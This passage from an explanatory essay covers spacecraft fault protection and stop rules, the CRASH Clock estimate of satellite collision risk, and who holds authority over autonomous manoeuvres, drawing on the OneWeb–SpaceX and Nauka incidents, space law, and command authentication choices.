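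NASA's rule that fault protection should complete time-critical events follows the same reasoning. For a burn, this means the spacecraft ignores faults that can wait, such as a failed instrument, and repairs those that threaten the burn, for instance by switching to a backup computer and relighting the engine. In the Mars example, a one-minute interruption leaves the burn 40 metres a second short, and the engine can make up most of that by running longer.

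Designers also have to replace the ordinary firing limits for an insertion burn. Lewis's limit made sense for a satellite holding its orientation, but it would end the burn within a quarter of a second. An unsuitable limit cut short NEAR's burn in 1998. The software still has to switch the engine off, which it can do once the accelerometers have measured the planned change in speed, with a timer as backup in case they fail.

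A spacecraft with restricted fault protection will ignore some real alarms along with the false ones. The restriction should therefore cover only the event itself and end automatically, or the spacecraft will fly on with reduced protection.

A spacecraft has even less opportunity to stop during a landing. Once a lander begins its final descent, it will reach the ground whatever its software does, and shutting down the engines makes it hit harder. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed after such a shutdown, so a landing system needs stronger evidence for stopping the engines than for keeping them running. A spacecraft approaching another satellite can reverse course for longer, because it can usually back away until contact. Backing away after contact could damage both craft.

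### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping can be safe for a satellite and still endanger its neighbours. Satellites in low orbit avoid one another with small thruster firings, so a stop rule that forbids thruster use also forbids avoidance. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, nearly a thousand a day (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). Operators move their satellites when the chance of a collision is still small, so skipping one manoeuvre is seldom disastrous, but the risk adds up if satellites skip them all.

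Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, estimate how soon a collision would come if every satellite in low orbit stopped manoeuvring. They call this time the CRASH Clock, short for Collision Realization And Significant Harm. They take the public catalogue of tracked satellites, debris and old rocket stages, work out how densely each altitude is filled, and treat the objects there as moving at random, like molecules in a gas. In a thin shell, objects of types i and j collide at the rate

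rate = v × V × nᵢ × nⱼ × Aᵢⱼ

v is their typical relative speed, about 10 kilometres a second, V is the volume of the shell, the two n's are the numbers of objects per cubic kilometre, and A is the target area they present to each other. When both objects are of the same type, the rate is halved to avoid counting each pair twice. The clock is one divided by the sum of the rates over all types and altitudes.

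The formula can be applied to the crowded shell near 550 kilometres, using a thickness of 30 kilometres, one satellite per five million cubic kilometres and a target area of 300 square metres. After halving, it gives about 0.09 collisions a day, or one every 11 days from that shell alone. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, left out the halving and got 5.3 days for the shell. It put the whole clock at 2.8 days for June 2025, a figure many news reports repeated. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* reported that the team had come to think 2.8 days was somewhat too short, and the revised paper gives 5.5 days for the whole clock.

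The revised clock stood at 164 days in January 2018, before SpaceX began launching Starlink. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page gives 3.8 days for January 2026 and 3.0 for March, and Thiele and colleagues give 2.5 for 4 May. These are average times to a collision, so one could happen sooner. The chance of at least one collision within time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the clock value.

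| Clock | Chance within 24 hours | Chance within three days |
|---|---|---|
| 164 days (January 2018) | 0.6% | 2% |
| 23 days (June 2025, smaller target areas) | 4% | 12% |
| 5.5 days (June 2025) | 17% | 42% |
| 2.5 days (May 2026) | 33% | 70% |

The two rows for June 2025 differ only in the target areas. The standard clock uses the larger areas, so it measures the wait for an approach close enough that a collision is possible. Thiele and colleagues prefer the larger areas because the smaller ones may underestimate the danger, but they acknowledge that policymakers need to decide whether the clock should mark possible or probable collisions. A later calculation supports the shorter times. In *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026) estimated areas from the objects' actual sizes and got about 4 days for January 2026 if all satellites lost the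 ability to manoeuvre. The two papers share an author, so the check is not fully independent.

The assumption of random motion may also be wrong at first, because operators arrange their constellations so that the satellites do not meet, and that order would take time to break down after a halt. Thiele and colleagues tested this by simulating the actual orbits. Objects passed within 100 metres of each other every 42 minutes, compared with a predicted 60, and one piece of debris came within 30 metres of a satellite in the first three hours. The simulation was run from a single starting point and counted close passes, not collisions. The model also leaves out debris too small to track and atmospheric drag, which would disorder the orbits faster.

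Somebody writing a stop rule needs the exact number, because it has to exceed the time that operators take to regain control. *'Crash Clock' reveals how soon satellite collisions would occur* reports that operators lost track of their satellites for days after a solar storm in 2003. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who did not work on the study, told Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that the exact number matters less than the trend, which is fair for a measure of crowding.

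All operators are unlikely to halt at once, but the clock hardly depends on that. For June 2025, the expected time to a collision involving a Starlink satellite was about 6 days, compared with 5.5 days for all objects. *Crash clock measures chance of satellite collisions* (Stuff, 2026) lists a bad software update and a cybersecurity event among the possible causes of a widespread loss of control, and either could affect one company's whole fleet. A stop rule could also do so if thousands of satellites carry it and meet the same condition.

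Petersen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if radiation from a nuclear explosion disabled nearly all satellites within a week and operators never regained control. They expect about 3 collisions in the first 15 days and 19 in the first year, compared with about one a year without the explosion. Drag then removes many of the dead satellites from the lower orbits, and after two years the clock has lengthened to about 470 days.

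A fleet can avoid much of this danger if a halt stops mission work but leaves collision avoidance running. Even a satellite that cannot use its thrusters can make itself a smaller target. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* describes a Starlink satellite that received a warning in August 2026 only 30 minutes before a close approach, too late to fire its engines. It turned its body and solar panels edge-on, which a tumbling satellite could not have done, and the other satellite passed 134 metres away.

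### The test a halt must pass

A halted state is safe only if it is stable, powered, reachable and harmless to others for longer than help takes to arrive. As an inequality:

shortest of (time stable, time powered, time reachable, time harmless) > time to notice + time to make contact + time to diagnose + time to repair

Stopping makes things worse if any one of these conditions fails. Power is often the tightest constraint, because some spacecraft cannot recover from a flat battery. TOMS-EP's battery could carry its normal load for about three hours without sunlight, and the electronics that controlled charging ran off that battery. If the battery had gone flat, sunlight on the panels could not have restarted the satellite.

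A healthy satellite can also be unreachable. Whenever the Lewis satellite switched computers on its own, it cleared the table that scheduled its transmissions, and the ground received no telemetry until controllers loaded a new one. A stop rule that restarts a computer also has to restore radio transmission.

On the other side of the inequality, the delay in noticing a problem can matter more than everything else. The four-hour response time that Thummala and colleagues calculate assumes that someone reads the telemetry at the first pass. Nobody was on duty to do that for Lewis. Once TOMS-EP's fuel was gone, it had roughly two weeks of good sunlight, and its leftover propellant gave it a few more days. Its engineers needed 15 days before they could begin the recovery.

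How long a halt stays harmless depends on how many satellites halt together. In the 550-kilometre shell described above, a single satellite that stops manoeuvring would wait about 53 years on average for a collision, even if no other satellite dodged it. If all 3,600 or so stop, the first collision comes in about 11 days. If a tenth stop and the rest steer around them, the wait is about a hundred times longer, or nearly three years, because the number of pairs that can no longer avoid each other grows with the square of the number halted. Debris would shorten that wait, but an operator that limits a doubtful update or an untested stop rule to a tenth of its fleet at a time has far longer to correct a mistake.

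## Who may act when authority is unclear?

Every stop rule depends on someone having the authority to order an action and to call it off. Authority here means permission to carry out a particular class of action. A controller gives this permission in real time by sending a burn command, and an operator gives it in advance by loading a rule for dodging debris. Either kind of permission can become unclear in flight, even when the spacecraft's sensors, engine and software are working properly.

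| What is unclear | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two operators should move | Satellites from two companies are heading for a close approach | Both move, or neither does |
| Which of two controllers commands a vehicle | One control centre runs a newly docked module and another runs the station | They push against each other, or the one that sees the problem cannot stop it |
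| Whether a permission still applies | Software starts a manoeuvre that made sense an hour ago | The spacecraft does something nobody wants any more |
| What a spacecraft may do alone | Jamming cuts it off from the people who approve its manoeuvres | It fails to act when it has to, or does something nobody would have approved |

Forged commands are a separate problem. In these four cases, everyone involved is who they appear to be.

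### Two operators who might both move

Two satellites heading for a close approach will miss each other if either one moves far enough, but the operators have to agree on which one moves. Suppose one operator's tracking data shows its own satellite passing 60 metres above the other, while the second operator's data, from different radars, shows the second satellite passing 50 metres above the first. Each operator sensibly raises its own satellite by a kilometre. Both think they have widened the gap, but the satellites are as close as before. They would also be as close if each operator had waited for the other, though neither would have used propellant.

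In April 2021, OneWeb and SpaceX had to settle who would act. OneWeb had launched 36 internet satellites on 25 March, and they had to climb past SpaceX's Starlink satellites. By OneWeb's account, reported in SpaceNews, the US Space Force unit that tracks objects in orbit warned that OneWeb-0178 was projected to pass about 60 metres from Starlink-1546 on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of a collision.

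Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, gave the company's account in a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio communications in the United States.

| Time | What happened, according to SpaceX |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 18:26 | OneWeb emails SpaceX, which replies within minutes that its satellite can manoeuvre |
| 2 April, 12:20 | OneWeb asks for details. SpaceX explains that its satellites dodge at a collision chance of 1 in 100,000, about 12 hours ahead |
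| 2 April, 17:30 | On a call, SpaceX offers to move its satellite manually. Both sides agree to wait for new tracking data |
| 2 April, 19:15 | OneWeb, which needs longer to plan, decides to move its own satellite and asks SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546. SpaceX does so |
| 2 April, 22:50 | OneWeb sends its manoeuvre plan |
| 3 April, 11:27 | OneWeb-0178 manoeuvres |

The satellites passed 1,120 metres apart by the Space Force's measurement and 1,072 metres by that of LeoLabs, a radar-tracking company.

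SpaceX and OneWeb agree that SpaceX switched off the automatic system, but they dispute why. OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, first told The Verge that SpaceX had done it so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely, which fits the filing. He later told the Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision. According to the NZ Herald, he also told a reporter that SpaceX did not answer OneWeb's emails at first, and that OneWeb's engineers would not accept a fully automated response because they "had no idea how it worked". SpaceX told the FCC that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied this the next day and stood by its story.

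SpaceX's account is more detailed, but neither company was neutral, because OneWeb was opposing SpaceX's request to move 2,825 satellites to lower orbits. *Elon Musk's SpaceX 'close call' crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious* (Smith, 2021) quotes SpaceX as saying that the chance of a collision never exceeded the threshold for a manoeuvre. But SpaceX's own filing puts the chance during the discussions between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is above the company's threshold, and says it had fallen below the threshold before OneWeb moved. The final distance between the satellites cannot show whether the move was necessary, because it includes the effect of the move.

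Whatever the reason for switching off the automatic system, doing so made sense. OneWeb had checked its plan against the path it expected Starlink-1546 to follow, and an automatic dodge would have made that check worthless. But switching the system off also left Starlink-1546 without automatic protection against other objects, and SpaceX's chronology lists no agreed time for switching it back on.

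A year earlier, the same companies had handled another close approach the opposite way. After they talked, the Starlink satellite moved out of the way automatically. Either arrangement works if both operators know which one they are using. Smith reports that McLaughlin later made a similar point, saying that an automated system is not enough when the other operator cannot understand what it is trying to do.

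### Nobody in reach could stop Nauka

On 29 July 2021, about three hours after Russia's 20-tonne Nauka laboratory docked with the International Space Station, Nauka's thrusters began firing to pull it away. Zebulon Scoville had just taken over as NASA's flight director in Houston. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, he said his Russian counterparts told him that Nauka could receive direct commands only from a ground station in Russia, and that the next pass was 70 minutes away. Controllers had not yet set up a way to command it through the station, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021).

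Controllers and crew could only push back by firing thrusters on the station's Zvezda module and then on a docked Progress cargo ship, in what Scoville called a "force fight". The station turned about 540 degrees, although NASA first reported 45. It lost contact with the ground twice, for four and seven minutes. Controllers locked the solar arrays and the crew locked the radiators to protect them from the strain.

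Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes. Scoville did not know why, but the module had reportedly run out of propellant. With fuller tanks, the thrusters could have kept firing for nearly an hour before anyone could command them to stop.

The people responsible for keeping the station steady depended on another team, which was out of contact, to command the module that was turning it. Operators can avoid this by agreeing before docking which team can shut down each vehicle's thrusters, and by keeping the arriving vehicle's thrusters disabled until that team can command them.

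Nauka also fired its engines under a permission that should have ended. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director for the Russian part of the station, blamed a brief software failure that led to a mistaken command to fire the engines "for withdrawal". Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, said a "human factor" might have played a part, according to DW's *Russia blames ISS incident on software glitch*. Withdrawal is normally a safe way to abandon an approach, but it becomes dangerous once the vehicles are joined. Permission to withdraw automatically should therefore end at docking, and an interlock should then keep the engines off.

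### A collision estimate is not an order

SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in six months, more than 1,100 a day. They now move when the estimated probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. In 2021 the threshold was 1 in 100,000, more than 30 times higher. Burak Oktenli, a researcher on autonomous systems at Georgetown University, uses the recent figures in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (2026) to show that a number in a settings file can decide how thousands of spacecraft move.

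He argues that an estimate of collision probability depends on tracking quality, assumptions about the objects' size and the model that predicts their paths. It also leaves out much of what matters in deciding whether to manoeuvre. A manoeuvre uses propellant, interrupts the satellite's work, creates new close approaches and makes other operators' forecasts out of date. Two encounters with the same probability may therefore call for different responses, for instance if one involves a crewed spacecraft or another satellite that is about to move.

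Oktenli concludes that a collision-avoidance system must keep evidence, decision and authority in separate layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain those positions are. The decision layer compares the options, including their drawbacks and the remaining risk. The authority layer sets out which kinds of manoeuvre the machine may start, under what conditions, and who can veto, extend or end that permission. Software that fires the thrusters whenever the estimated collision probability crosses a threshold merges all three layers.

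An operator could reply that it grants authority by choosing the threshold. Oktenli partly accepts this, saying that human judgment remains in code and settings chosen months or years before. But separate layers for evidence and permission allow the permission to change while the evidence stays the same. When SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546, it removed the satellite's permission to act on the risk estimate without changing the estimate itself.

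Oktenli would authorise small, reversible adjustments in advance, within set limits, because requiring a person to approve each one could itself be dangerous at the scale of a modern fleet. Larger moves, moves near protected regions and cases where another spacecraft's intentions are unclear would need stronger evidence, coordination with others or new human approval.

"Reversible" needs a careful definition in orbit. A push of one centimetre a second leaves a satellite about 2.6 kilometres behind its place after a day. An equal push the other way restores the original orbit but doesn't close the gap. To return to its place over the next day, the satellite instead needs an opposite push of two centimetres a second, then a push of one centimetre a second to stop there. Undoing the move completely uses three times as much propellant as the original push. A usable limit on reversible moves would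 specify the size of the push and how soon the satellite must correct it.

### When permission should shrink

The most distinctive part of Oktenli's proposal is authority contraction, in which a machine's permissions narrow, and never widen, as its evidence or communications get worse. His reasons for narrowing them include old data, growing uncertainty, disagreement between models, doubt about whether the other object can manoeuvre, and failed coordination. He also rules out giving the machine more freedom merely because time is running out.

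The rule has a simple mathematical form. Let A be the set of actions a spacecraft may take without asking:

A(worse conditions) ⊆ A(better conditions)

Everything the spacecraft may do in bad conditions must also be something it may do in good ones.

One objection is that contraction could disable a satellite just when it has to move. Suppose a satellite loses contact with the ground and its tracking data grows old while debris approaches. The lost contact and the old data are both reasons to shrink A, and if A becomes empty, the satellite cannot move out of the way.

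Oktenli replies that contraction "does not require paralysis". The satellite may still watch, request new observations, prepare options and carry out the safest response that its operators have already authorised for poor evidence. In the notation above, the operators must add a second condition:

A(worst conditions) ≠ ∅

This answers the objection only if a safe response exists and somebody has chosen it before the emergency. The Lewis spacecraft, whose software disabled both sets of thrusters, shows the danger of having no response left. Moving may also be wrong if the data is too poor to show which way to go. Turning edge-on to the approaching object is a better candidate for the minimum set of actions. It reduces the collision risk without removing it, and it hardly changes the orbit, so it barely disturbs anybody else's plans.

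The evidence for contraction is mostly argument so far. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes a small wheeled robot with four levels of authority, from full autonomy down to safe mode. The robot loses authority when a score for trust in its sensors falls below 0.6, and regains it only after a minimum wait and once the score is above 0.8 (a form of hysteresis). Oktenli has planned seven experiments, including false sensor data and a lost radio link, but the page describes the hardware as still under construction. Even a successful rover test would not show that contraction is safe for satellites, because at the lowest level the rover turns off all its motors, which a satellite often cannot do safely.

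### Satellites that must decide while jammed

Military planners have the strongest reason to want a spacecraft's authority to expand rather than contract. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an essay in the online magazine The Space Review, describes an American missile-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with only seconds to evade an approaching spacecraft. It argues that a satellite whose links an enemy has jammed must act alone to survive, and recommends that the US Space Force define thresholds beyond which its satellites may decide for themselves. The Space Review (2026) lists Oktenli as the author, so the essay is not an independent check on his ideas.

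A radio signal covers the 36,000 kilometres between the ground and geosynchronous orbit in about an eighth of a second, so the essay is wrong to blame part of the problem there on a "massive light-time delay". The delay comes from the time people need to understand the threat and obtain approval. Jamming is the better argument, since it can block an order however quickly somebody gives it.

Oktenli's two essays are hard to reconcile as written. In June he wanted the machine to decide for itself once its links failed, but in September he wanted its permissions to shrink then. Both positions can hold if the satellite already has permission to evade while its links are working, and jamming removes other permissions but not that one. Commanders would then have to accept automatic evasion even when they are watching and could have decided for themselves. They could keep a veto, but jamming would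 remove that too, so they should authorise only evasive moves they could accept without one.

An enemy can use jamming to exploit the rules a satellite follows when it loses contact. Jamming can keep a satellite from moving if the rules forbid manoeuvres without contact, or provoke it into wasting propellant or alarming another country if they give it more freedom. Fixing a short list of permitted moves in advance limits what the enemy gains.

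*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes the manager of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as saying that people can approve every decision in peacetime but that automation will increase as a threat accelerates. An interceptor that waits for permission may miss its only chance to stop a missile. This argument applies poorly to ordinary collision avoidance, because satellite operators usually have hours or days of warning about debris.

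Oktenli's June essay proposes "deferred accountability" for decisions that nobody can approve at the time. The satellite records every decision it makes on its own in a log that nobody can alter, and the chain of command audits the log when contact returns. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* (2026) recommends that such a record include what the system observed and how confident it was, the options it considered and their scores, and the version of the model it used. The essay also calls for a record of the authority the system claimed, and a named person or office with the power to override it.

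An audit can show who was responsible for a decision and improve the next one, but it cannot undo a burn. It also needs a surviving record, and the Lewis satellite's recorder had stopped playing back before the satellite was lost. A spacecraft acting alone should therefore transmit a short summary of each decision as soon as it can, without waiting for a full download.

### What the law settles

The basic law is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate country. Under Article VIII, the country that registered a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VII makes launching countries liable for damage, and Article IX requires countries to consult others before an activity that could harmfully interfere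 with theirs.

These duties help most in deciding who may command a vehicle. A company cannot take over a foreign satellite that is in its way, because control remains with the country of registry. But a sale can make responsibility unclear, because ownership can change while the registration stays the same. An essay listed by The Space Review argues that when an Australian company bought an imaging satellite already in orbit, the sale exposed a gap in Australia's supervision.

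The treaty has no rule for which of two operators should move, and it does not mention decisions by machines. Jesús Bernal Allende, a legal consultant, argues in Kratos' *Constellations podcast episode 239* that continuing supervision made sense when people checked in regularly, but breaks down when thousands of satellites decide faster than anyone can review. Article VI gives some support to a less drastic reading, because it requires countries to supervise private activities but does not require an official to approve each manoeuvre. A regulator could meet that duty by approving the rules an operator loads, requiring reports of changes and auditing the results.

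Regulators do not yet have a settled way to supervise autonomous spacecraft. *Clearing the Path to Mission Authorization* (2025), from AIAA, the professional body for American aerospace engineers, says the United States meets its treaty duty but has no explicit process for newer activities such as satellite servicing. It recommends that companies certify themselves and report any substantial change from the operations they proposed. That would be light supervision for software that chooses its own manoeuvres, because retraining a model could change a satellite's behaviour without changing its stated mission.

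Bernal Allende proposes a stricter system in an interview with Kratos, a satellite communications company. Operators would register what their machines may decide, and a machine could bind its operator only within that scope. If a machine acted outside its scope, the operator would be liable even if the action helped, because other operators could not have predicted it. This rule would encourage operators to describe their systems accurately. It could also penalise an unregistered manoeuvre that prevented a collision, so the registered scope would have to include emergency responses.

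### Who gives way

Operators have had to work out how to coordinate among themselves. The European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite in September 2019 to avoid a Starlink satellite after trouble coordinating with SpaceX. The agency's director of operations said in 2021 that the two had since agreed on how to work together. Some operators still have no direct contact with each other. According to The Space Review, SpaceX checked for close approaches between its satellites and China's space station and passed the results to the US State Department, but a SpaceX vice president said he did not know what happened after that.

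The newest general rules are in ISO 23705, *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* (2026). Under this standard, tracking services warn of dangerous approaches, and the spacecraft's owners and operators decide what to do unless they have agreed otherwise. Operators must act when the risk exceeds the limits set by whoever oversees them. They must also coordinate avoidance manoeuvres, in real time or by prior agreement, with the operators of any active spacecraft that might come close. The standard recommends that operators tell each other at least once how they interpret the manoeuvring rules and what they plan to do, even if the other spacecraft cannot move.

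ISO 23705 sorts spacecraft into six categories by their ability to manoeuvre. Four cover spacecraft that cannot move, those that can move only slightly, those that can change course within one orbit, and crewed stations. The other two cover automated avoidance, one for manoeuvres computed on the ground and the other for those computed on board. According to the standard, people can only infer on-board decisions from simulation or their understanding of the system. OneWeb made a similar complaint in 2021. A category alone does not solve this problem, because the other operator also needs to know the threshold, timing and likely direction of the move.

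The standard leaves it to a companion, ISO 9490, to set rules about which category gives way. Commercial services have begun to put such rules into software. Satcat's *Collision Avoidance* describes a "Rules of the Road" protocol that assigns responsibility for a manoeuvre and notifies both operators. An operator can declare in advance that its satellites manoeuvre automatically. Satcat follows advice from the Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, that operators should not manoeuvre at the same time without coordinating. A label such as "Auto-Maneuver" shows the other operator who expects to move, but not what happens if that satellite fails to move.

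Oktenli therefore wants operators to share who has accepted responsibility for a manoeuvre, for what period and when the arrangement ends. The ending matters because the other operator may wait until it is too late if a promise to move never ends, and both satellites may move if a promise to stay still ends without notice.

### A stop rule for unclear authority

A designer can handle these cases by treating permission as a record with an expiry time. The rule below covers thruster firings that change the orbit and any firing while docked. It excludes the small firings that keep a free-flying spacecraft pointed correctly, because blocking them could cause a loss like that of the Lewis spacecraft.

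| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| What the software checks | Before firing, find a permission that names who gave it, the type of manoeuvre, the largest change in speed, any conditions such as "not docked", and the time it expires |
| When to stop | The permission is missing or has expired, its conditions do not hold, or another controller or operator has the right to move during the same period |
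| How long | Start a firing only after three valid checks in a row, one second apart. Stop one already under way after three failed checks, unless it has passed its commitment point |
| Default | Do not fire. Stay on the path last shared with other operators, keep power, pointing, radio and fault protection running, and ask for a decision. Turn edge-on if an object is approaching |
| Expiry | Every hold for another operator ends at an agreed time before the close approach. After that, the spacecraft may make one avoidance manoeuvre that its operator authorised in advance, if the risk still exceeds the agreed limit |
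| Who lifts it | A named controller issues a new permission. The return of the radio link does not restore an old one |

The expiry time has to give the slower operator enough time to act. In a hypothetical case, people plan satellite A's manoeuvres, while satellite B dodges automatically. A's team needs up to six hours to plan and check a burn, and up to three more to contact the satellite. If they claim the manoeuvre 12 hours before the close approach, they can finish it with three hours left.

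| Time before the close approach | If A's team claims the manoeuvre | If nobody claims it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours | B holds while A's team prepares | Neither moves |
| 12 to 3 hours | A may move, B holds | B may move, A holds |
| 3 hours to 1 hour | A's permission has expired, B may move if the risk remains | B may move, A holds |
| Less than 1 hour | Neither fires, both turn edge-on | Neither fires, both turn edge-on |

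The two satellites never have permission to fire at the same time, and if A does nothing, B still has two hours to act. The last hour reflects ISO's guidance that a manoeuvre works best at least half an orbit ahead, about 47 minutes at 500 kilometres. If A has moved but its confirmation never arrives, B could manoeuvre to avoid a path that A has already left. B's software should therefore choose a manoeuvre that avoids both A's original path and the one A's team announced.

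The condition "not docked" would have forbidden Nauka's engine firing. But the command came from a software failure, and a check in the same software could have failed too. A separate circuit should therefore enforce the condition by keeping the engine valves closed from docking until controllers have a working way to command the module.

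## What if the commands may not be genuine?

A permission protects a spacecraft only if the spacecraft can tell who sent it. A satellite in low orbit passes over much of the Earth, and anyone beneath it with a suitable transmitter can send it a signal. Operators therefore use command authentication, a cryptographic check that a command came from a holder of the right key and that nobody altered it on the way. It is hard to decide what the spacecraft should do when a command fails the check, because the cause may be innocent and the spacecraft may have to respond before anyone can investigate.

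### How a spacecraft checks a command

In the simplest arrangement, the ground and the spacecraft hold copies of the same secret key, a long random number. The ground's computer combines the key with the command and a counter to produce a short code called a tag:

tag = F(key, counter, command)

The transmission contains the command, counter and tag, but not the key. The spacecraft recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key and accepts the command only if the two tags match. Cryptographers design F so that changing one digit of the command changes the tag unpredictably. A forger without the key can only guess the tag, and a guess at a 32-bit tag has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

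Some spacecraft use digital signatures instead. The ground signs each command with a private key, and the spacecraft checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so someone who copied it from the spacecraft could not use it to forge commands.

The command counter guards against replays, in which somebody records a genuine command and sends it again later. Suppose the last command a spacecraft accepted was number 5,000, and its software accepts any of the next 100 numbers. It will accept commands 5,001 to 5,100 and refuse a recording of command 4,990. Accepting a range of numbers allows for a few commands getting lost.

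Thummala and colleagues describe a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre cubes, that keeps the same cryptographic keys for its whole life and listens to one ground station, whereas a navigation satellite may change its keys regularly over 15 years and take commands from several stations. They conclude that guidance should set objectives for each kind of mission instead of one checklist. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of threats to spacecraft and defences against them, includes the objective that command links should have authentication and replay protection even when the operator has no need to keep the commands secret.

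### What a valid tag does not prove

A valid authentication tag proves that the sender had the key, but not that the sender was entitled to use it or that the command is a good idea.

| Question | What answers it | What can get through otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Did a key holder send this, unaltered? | The tag | A forged command |
| Is it new? | The counter | A recording of last week's burn |
| May this key holder order this action? | A list of permissions for each key | A burn sent with the camera team's key |
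| Is the action safe now? | A check against the spacecraft's current state | A correct command at the wrong moment |

The February 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service shows how much damage legitimate commands can do. According to Thummala and colleagues, the attackers used trusted access on the ground to send genuine management commands, which wiped the memory of tens of thousands of customers' terminals but did not harm the satellite. SPARTA describes the equivalent danger for a spacecraft, where commands from a compromised control centre come from the right antenna in the right format, so the signal looks normal.

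Authorized senders also make mistakes. In July 2023, NASA's controllers sent Voyager 2 commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, and they lost contact with the spacecraft for about two weeks.

One defence is to give different keys to different roles, so that a stolen key gives access to only part of the spacecraft. Ingols and Skowyra (2019) sketch such a scheme in *Guidelines for Secure Small Satellite Design and Implementation*, and note that anyone with stolen credentials gains the real user's privileges. The other is the runtime assurance already described, which blocks an unsafe command whoever sent it. Thummala and colleagues would also let the spacecraft's orbit affect which commands it accepts. For example, a command that arrives when none of the operator's stations is in view deserves suspicion. That rule needs care, because in an emergency an operator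 may have to borrow a station that is not on the spacecraft's list of known stations.

### A failed check with five minutes left

In Thummala and colleagues' example of the five-minute imaging window, the command to manoeuvre arrives and fails its check. Operators on the ground cannot investigate in time, so the software has to reject the command, accept it within limits, or switch to a more cautious mode and lose the image. They say the choice must follow rules written in advance, but not which option is best.

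An expected-loss calculation helps settle it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing an image counts as a loss of 1, a period in safe mode as 20, and a hostile command as 1,000 (the whole satellite). Suppose also that 99% of failed commands are innocent, and that limits on what the spacecraft will do reduce the loss from a hostile command to 50.

| Response | Loss if the command is genuine (99%) | Loss if it is hostile (1%) | Expected loss |
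|---|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Accept it in full | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Accept it within limits | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Enter safe mode | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Rejecting the command is about ten times better than accepting it in full, even though the command is almost certainly genuine. If q is the chance that a failed command is hostile, full acceptance is better only when

1,000q < 1 − q

which means that q must be below about one in a thousand. An operator would need a long record to be that confident. By a standard statistical rule, if n failures have all been innocent, the hostile share is below 3/n with 95% confidence. It would therefore take about 3,000 innocent failures without a single hostile one.

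Even from that record, we could learn little about an attacker who has only just taken an interest. Curbo and Falco (2023) point out in *A Research Agenda for Space Flight Software Security* that fault tolerance treats failures as random, whereas an attacker deliberately stresses the system in ways its designers did not expect. They also found little public literature on attacks against spacecraft, so any value of q is largely a guess.

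Uncertainty about q undermines limited acceptance, the option that looks best in the table. If a spacecraft obeys commands that fail authentication, even within limits, attackers have a reason to send them. If more than about 2% of failed commands are hostile, rejection becomes the better choice again. The damage also accumulates, since 20 hostile commands with a loss of 50 each equal the loss of the whole satellite. SPARTA's guidance is against any mode in which a spacecraft can bypass required command authentication, and limited acceptance would be such a mode. The only safe limit is to allow nothing beyond what the spacecraft could already have done without the command.

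Rejecting a command need not mean losing the image. The spacecraft can report whether the tag or the counter failed, and which counter value it expects. If the ground station is still in view, controllers may have time to correct a mismatched counter and send the command again. Meanwhile, the spacecraft carries on with the last plan that passed its check.

### When the command is an avoidance burn

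Suppose instead that the failed command orders the spacecraft to dodge debris. The close approach is an hour away, and the burn has to start within five minutes. A collision would also mean a loss of 1,000, and the burn would remove that risk if the command is genuine. If the command is hostile, the sender has invented the danger.

| Chance of collision without the burn | Expected loss from rejecting | Expected loss from accepting |
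|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 in 20 | 49.5 | 10 |

Rejecting an ordinary avoidance command does less expected harm than losing the image, because operators dodge when the chance of a collision is still very small. Rejecting the command becomes the worse choice when that chance exceeds about 1 in 100, or about 1 in 1,000 if debris would make a collision ten times as harmful.

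The table seems to favour obeying a command that failed its check when the chance is 1 in 20, but the spacecraft has to know that chance. If the figure arrived with the failed command, the spacecraft should trust it no more than the command. If it came from an earlier, authenticated warning or from the spacecraft's own calculation, the spacecraft can act on it without the command.

Operators can therefore load an authenticated burn one pass earlier, set to run at a given time unless an authenticated cancellation arrives. If the last message then fails authentication, the satellite still makes the burn. Some of these burns will turn out to be unnecessary and waste a little propellant, and other operators need to know about the planned burn in advance.

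### Why a genuine command can fail

Radio noise is unlikely to make a command's authentication tag fail, because command links usually use a separate error-detecting code to discard garbled messages before the authentication check. A damaged key or counter on board is a more likely cause. Charged particles can flip a single bit in a spacecraft's memory, and Thummala and colleagues list the effects on the data used for authentication.

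| Where the bit flips | What happens |
|---|---|
| The key | Every genuine command fails from then on |
| The number that selects which key to use | Genuine commands fail, and hostile ones may pass if the software selects a leftover test key |
| The setting that requires authentication | The spacecraft may accept commands without checking them |
| The replay counter | Genuine commands look old, or old recordings look new |

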